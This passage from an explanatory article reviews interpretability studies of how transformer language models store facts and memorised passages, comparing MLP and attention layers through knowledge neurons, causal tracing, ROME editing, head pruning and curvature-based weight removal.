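| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (2, 0, 1.5) | (2, 0, 1.5) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 2, 1.5) | (0, 2, 1.5) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 0 | (5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The total is (2, 2, 3), so "year" wins, although no single neuron ranks it first.

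Earlier neural memories used softmax to make the coefficients add up to 1. An MLP layer has no such step, so its coefficients grow with the norm of its input. But in the model Geva and colleagues studied, LayerNorm comes before each MLP layer, so the coefficients could not grow with the norm of the residual stream.

That model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each and was trained on Wikipedia articles. Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons per layer at random and found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that gave each neuron its highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for all 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the sentence beginnings. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were simple, such as ending with the word "substitutes".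 In layers 10 to 16, more of them concerned meaning, such as being about television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues compared the top-ranked word for each value with the word that followed the text that most strongly activated its key. The two matched for up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers and almost never in layers 1 to 10. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004%, so some neurons do link a pattern to its next word, but most don't do so in this simple way.

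A layer's output also usually combines many neurons, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of them. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word differed from that of every neuron in it, as in the table. When a neuron's top-ranked word did match the layer's, it was often a very common one such as "the" or "of".

These results show that MLP neurons detect patterns in text and change the predictions accordingly, but they are weaker evidence of memorisation. A neuron that detects time ranges also works on sentences the model has never processed, so it has learned something general. The lookup form does not show whether a layer has memorised anything either, because every MLP layer has that form.

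### Neurons for single facts

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched BERT, a model that fills in blanks, for neurons that express particular facts. They used 27,738 facts, each worded in about nine ways.

Dai and colleagues scored each neuron by raising its value from zero to its usual level and adding up the effects on the probability of the right answer. The score therefore equals the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero. For example, a fall from 60% to 50% gives a score of 0.10. For each wording of a fact, they identified the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score, then kept only those that passed this threshold for most wordings.

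This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Dai and colleagues adjusted the sharing requirement until the average lay between two and five, so the figure is weak evidence of how BERT stores facts.

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect. The fall is nearly guaranteed, because the method picks neurons whose removal hurts the answer. A test on new text from the web is more informative. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on text that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on text that mentioned only the first part.

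*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), however, argues that the neurons may respond to wording, and some of Dai and colleagues' examples fit this objection. The two texts that most activated the neurons for Dublin both contained the phrase "the capital and largest city of", while one of the texts that activated them least called Dublin an "iconic destination". A neuron that detects talk of capital cities would behave in the same way without storing anything about Ireland. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, also shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts of different types.

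Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the knowledge neurons' values and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. They searched only MLP layers, so we cannot tell from their results whether attention matters less.

### Tracing and rewriting facts

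Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, compared the two kinds of layer directly. Their method, causal tracing, runs GPT-2 XL three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. The first run is normal, and the researchers record the vectors inside the network.
2. In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable.
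3. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore some of the recorded vectors at one token, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the example) recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about the subject, and that later attention layers carry them to the end of the prompt.

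They tested this account by writing new facts into a single MLP layer. Their method, ROME, treats the layer's second matrix W₂ as a store that should return a vector v when the neurons have the values k. Here k represents the subject, and v is an output that makes the model give the new answer. ROME changes the matrix to

W₂ + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − W₂k) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C describes how neuron values vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. If C is the identity matrix, another subject whose neuron values are perpendicular to k gets the same output as before. A subject whose neuron values have the same length as k but are at 60 degrees to it gets half of the output change that k gets.

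The table shows results for 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns give the share of cases where the new answer was more probable than the old one. The last column covers similar subjects for which the old answer was still correct, and gives the share of cases where that answer remained more probable.

| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, other wordings | Old answer, similar subjects |
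|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME's edits carried over to new wordings and mostly left facts about similar subjects unchanged, but they worked in only one direction. Editing where the model places the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's famous landmark, and changing that answer takes a separate edit.

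GPT-2 XL has LayerNorm before every MLP layer, so these results also show that an MLP layer in a language model can recall a fact from the direction of its input.

It is less clear that ROME rewrites a fact where the model originally stored it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if causal tracing finds the right layer, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. They tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero in most other layers.

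Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and that adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. Because nearly all edits succeeded, tracing had little variation left to explain within a layer, but it also added little when they used other success measures and editing methods.

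A successful edit thus shows that an MLP layer can hold a fact, as the capacity experiments had already suggested, but not that the fact was there before the edit. Hase and colleagues compared MLP layers only with one another, so their results do not contradict Meng and colleagues' finding that the tracing effect is larger for MLP layers than for attention.

### One fact, many wordings

Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that different wordings shared. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured how many neurons were shared. Their score is the number of neurons selected for at least two wordings divided by the number selected for any. If the neurons selected are 1 and 2 for one wording, 2 and 3 for another, and 4 for a third, only one of the four neurons is selected more than once, so the score is 0.25.

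At a fixed threshold, three methods of finding neurons all classed 42% of facts in GPT-2 as inconsistent, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. These percentages depend on the threshold, but overlap was low even among facts above it. In Llama 3 8B, those facts had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19.

Chen and colleagues then erased facts by setting the weights of their neurons to zero. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, erasing the neurons for one wording had a success score of 0.34 on that wording and only 0.04 on others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings of an inconsistent fact raised the score on other wordings to 0.40, but it also increased the model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on ordinary text by 105%. This is a lot of damage for removing one fact, and it suggests that the model uses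 these neurons for much else.

Chen and colleagues propose instead that neurons correspond to particular ways of asking about a fact, and that attention selects which neurons become active. This hypothesis, which they call query localisation, would explain why a fact has no fixed set of neurons. Facts could still be stored in the MLP layers, since attention always helps to determine an MLP layer's input. If attention gathers different information from two wordings, different neurons can respond and still lead to the same answer.

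### Reciting passages

Researchers test for verbatim memory by giving a model the start of a training passage and having it repeatedly choose the most probable next token. They usually count the passage as memorised if the next 32 or 50 tokens exactly match the original text.

Small disturbances can make a model fail a test of exact recitation. If it gets each token right 98% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete 50 tokens without a mistake only 36% of the time. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised by the same models. They suspect that small numerical differences between computers caused this. Damage to almost any part of a model might therefore stop it from reciting a passage, wherever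 that passage is stored.

In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) altered attention in one block at a time. They made every token attend only to itself, so the block could no longer move information between tokens, and left the MLP layers unchanged. They tested two GPT-Neo models and four Pythia models, with 15,000 heavily memorised passages for each family.

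In early blocks, this change made the models produce gibberish. In the last quarter of GPT-Neo-1.3B, it greatly reduced recitation but had little effect on standard benchmark scores. Recitation fell less in larger models. Menta and colleagues concluded that attention in the deeper blocks is mainly responsible for memorisation.

The experiment shows that recitation needs attention in the deep layers, but not that the passages are stored there. If an MLP layer stores the next word of a passage but needs information about the preceding words to find it, cutting off attention would stop the recitation without removing the stored word. Menta and colleagues did not run a similar test on MLP layers, so they could not compare the two.

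In a newer experiment, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They gave each head a switch and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on Wikipedia text. The table compares removing these heads with removing the same number at random.

| Model | Heads removed | Heads left | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Passages recited |
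|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| GPT-2 XL | Selected | 471 | 9.16 | 473 |
| GPT-2 XL | Random | 471 | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | None | 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Selected | 628 | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Random | 628 | 18.30 | 4,326 |

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro cut recitation in GPT-2 XL by 91.5% by removing selected attention heads, and the model's predictions on Wikipedia text improved. In Pythia-2.8B, removing selected heads stopped more recitation than removing random ones and did much less damage to the model. General damage therefore cannot explain the whole effect. However, they measured perplexity on the kind of text they had used to choose the heads, so the models may have become worse at other text.

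They also found that memorised passages made attention heads concentrate more sharply on single tokens. After the removal, the remaining heads spread their attention more widely, and the models became less confident about the memorised passages, while their confidence on other passages barely changed. But the other passages were less predictable to begin with. The researchers did not examine the MLP layers.

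Eichin and colleagues studied MLP and attention layers at saved stages of Pythia's training. They simulated a training step on a passage, measured how closely the change in the weights matched the direction that would lower the loss on that passage, and split this alignment between the parts of the network. MLP layers contributed the most for memorised passages. They have more parameters than attention layers, which tends to raise their share, but this cannot explain why they contributed about twice as much for memorised passages as for passages the models had not memorised.

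Their test of what recitation depends on gave a different result. They used the same measurements to find the weights that had contributed most to memorising, excluding the embeddings, and set them to zero. In Pythia-1B, zeroing 0.002% of the parameters was enough to stop the model reciting any of the memorised passages they tested. Most of these weights were in attention layers. In models of up to one billion parameters, disabling a single attention head could have the same effect.

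One head is unlikely to contain the text of all these passages. More plausibly, it supplies something that every recitation needs, such as information about the preceding tokens. Training on a passage could then change the MLP layers most, even though recall fails without that head. Eichin and colleagues studied only 32 passages of each type per model, so a shared head may matter less for memorised text in general.

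The dependence between layers complicates other measurements too. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) compared models with and without added noise and found that noise changed MLP layers more than attention heads. The paper suggests this may be because an MLP layer receives the combined output of all the heads, including their errors.

### What remains when memorised text is gone

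The studies of memorised passages so far mostly damaged attention layers. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) changed only MLP layers and compared the effects on recitation, factual recall and reasoning.

One method for locating memorised passages uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. For a single memorised passage, a few directions in the space of weights have high curvature. These directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature is low when averaged over many texts. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and zero for the rest has an average of 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1. Removing the directions with low average curvature should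 therefore remove memorised passages first.

To estimate the averages, Merullo and colleagues split each weight matrix into pairs of one input direction and one output direction. A pair's curvature is approximately how strongly inputs vary along the input direction multiplied by how strongly gradients vary along the output direction. The researchers kept the pairs with the largest products until those products added up to 60% of the total, and deleted the other pairs. For example, if the values are 4 and 1 for two input directions and 3 and 1 for two output directions, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. They would keep only the first pair, since 12 is 60% of 20.

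They applied this to three of the 32 MLP layers in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. Exact recitation of passages from its training data fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Allowing up to a quarter of the tokens to differ raised the second figure only to 8.8%, so most of the failures involved more than an occasional wrong token. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained on different tasks.

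| Task | Share of original accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reciting passages and famous quotations | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Both kinds of factual question require the model to understand a question and give an answer, but the edit did more harm when the model also had to supply the fact. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% on questions about the chief executives of companies, but hardly changed on common facts, such as a country's largest city.

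Arithmetic is harder to classify. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same working as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. The original model may have memorised some sums, or it may calculate them with precise weights that other tasks rarely use. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, so weights with low average curvature do not necessarily store memorised content.

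A cruder edit, which removed the smallest components of the matrices in one MLP layer without using curvature, also reduced recitation, to 3.0%, at about the same perplexity. The loss of recitation is therefore weak evidence that curvature identifies memories. The differences between tasks and an experiment with an image model are more informative.

In that experiment, Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with wrong labels on 10% of its images, then edited its first and last MLP layers. Before the edit, the model gave the wrong label from training for 81.6% of the mislabelled images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the wrong label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Each memorised item was a single label, so the drop cannot be explained by one early error spoiling the rest of a long sequence. General damage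 cannot explain it either, because a damaged model would not have improved. The MLP layers must have contained something that the model needed to reproduce the wrong labels but did not need to classify images correctly.

Together with causal tracing, this evidence for memory in MLP layers is strongest for single associations, such as an image's wrong label or a rare fact about a named subject. For whole passages, changing either MLP layers or attention stops recitation, and no experiment has yet shown how the stored text is divided between them. A fairer comparison would damage each kind of layer until the loss on ordinary text rose by the same amount, then count single-token errors in memorised passages and in equally predictable new ones.

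The evidence also suggests that MLP layers do much besides memory. Many of the patterns detected by the neurons that Geva and colleagues studied apply to any text, and in the random-attention model that added ten-digit numbers, the MLP layers had to do most of the calculation. Merullo and colleagues' edit left logical reasoning almost intact, but this does not show what share of MLP weights serves memory, because the reasoning could depend on the weights they kept, on the 29 MLP layers they did not edit, or on attention.
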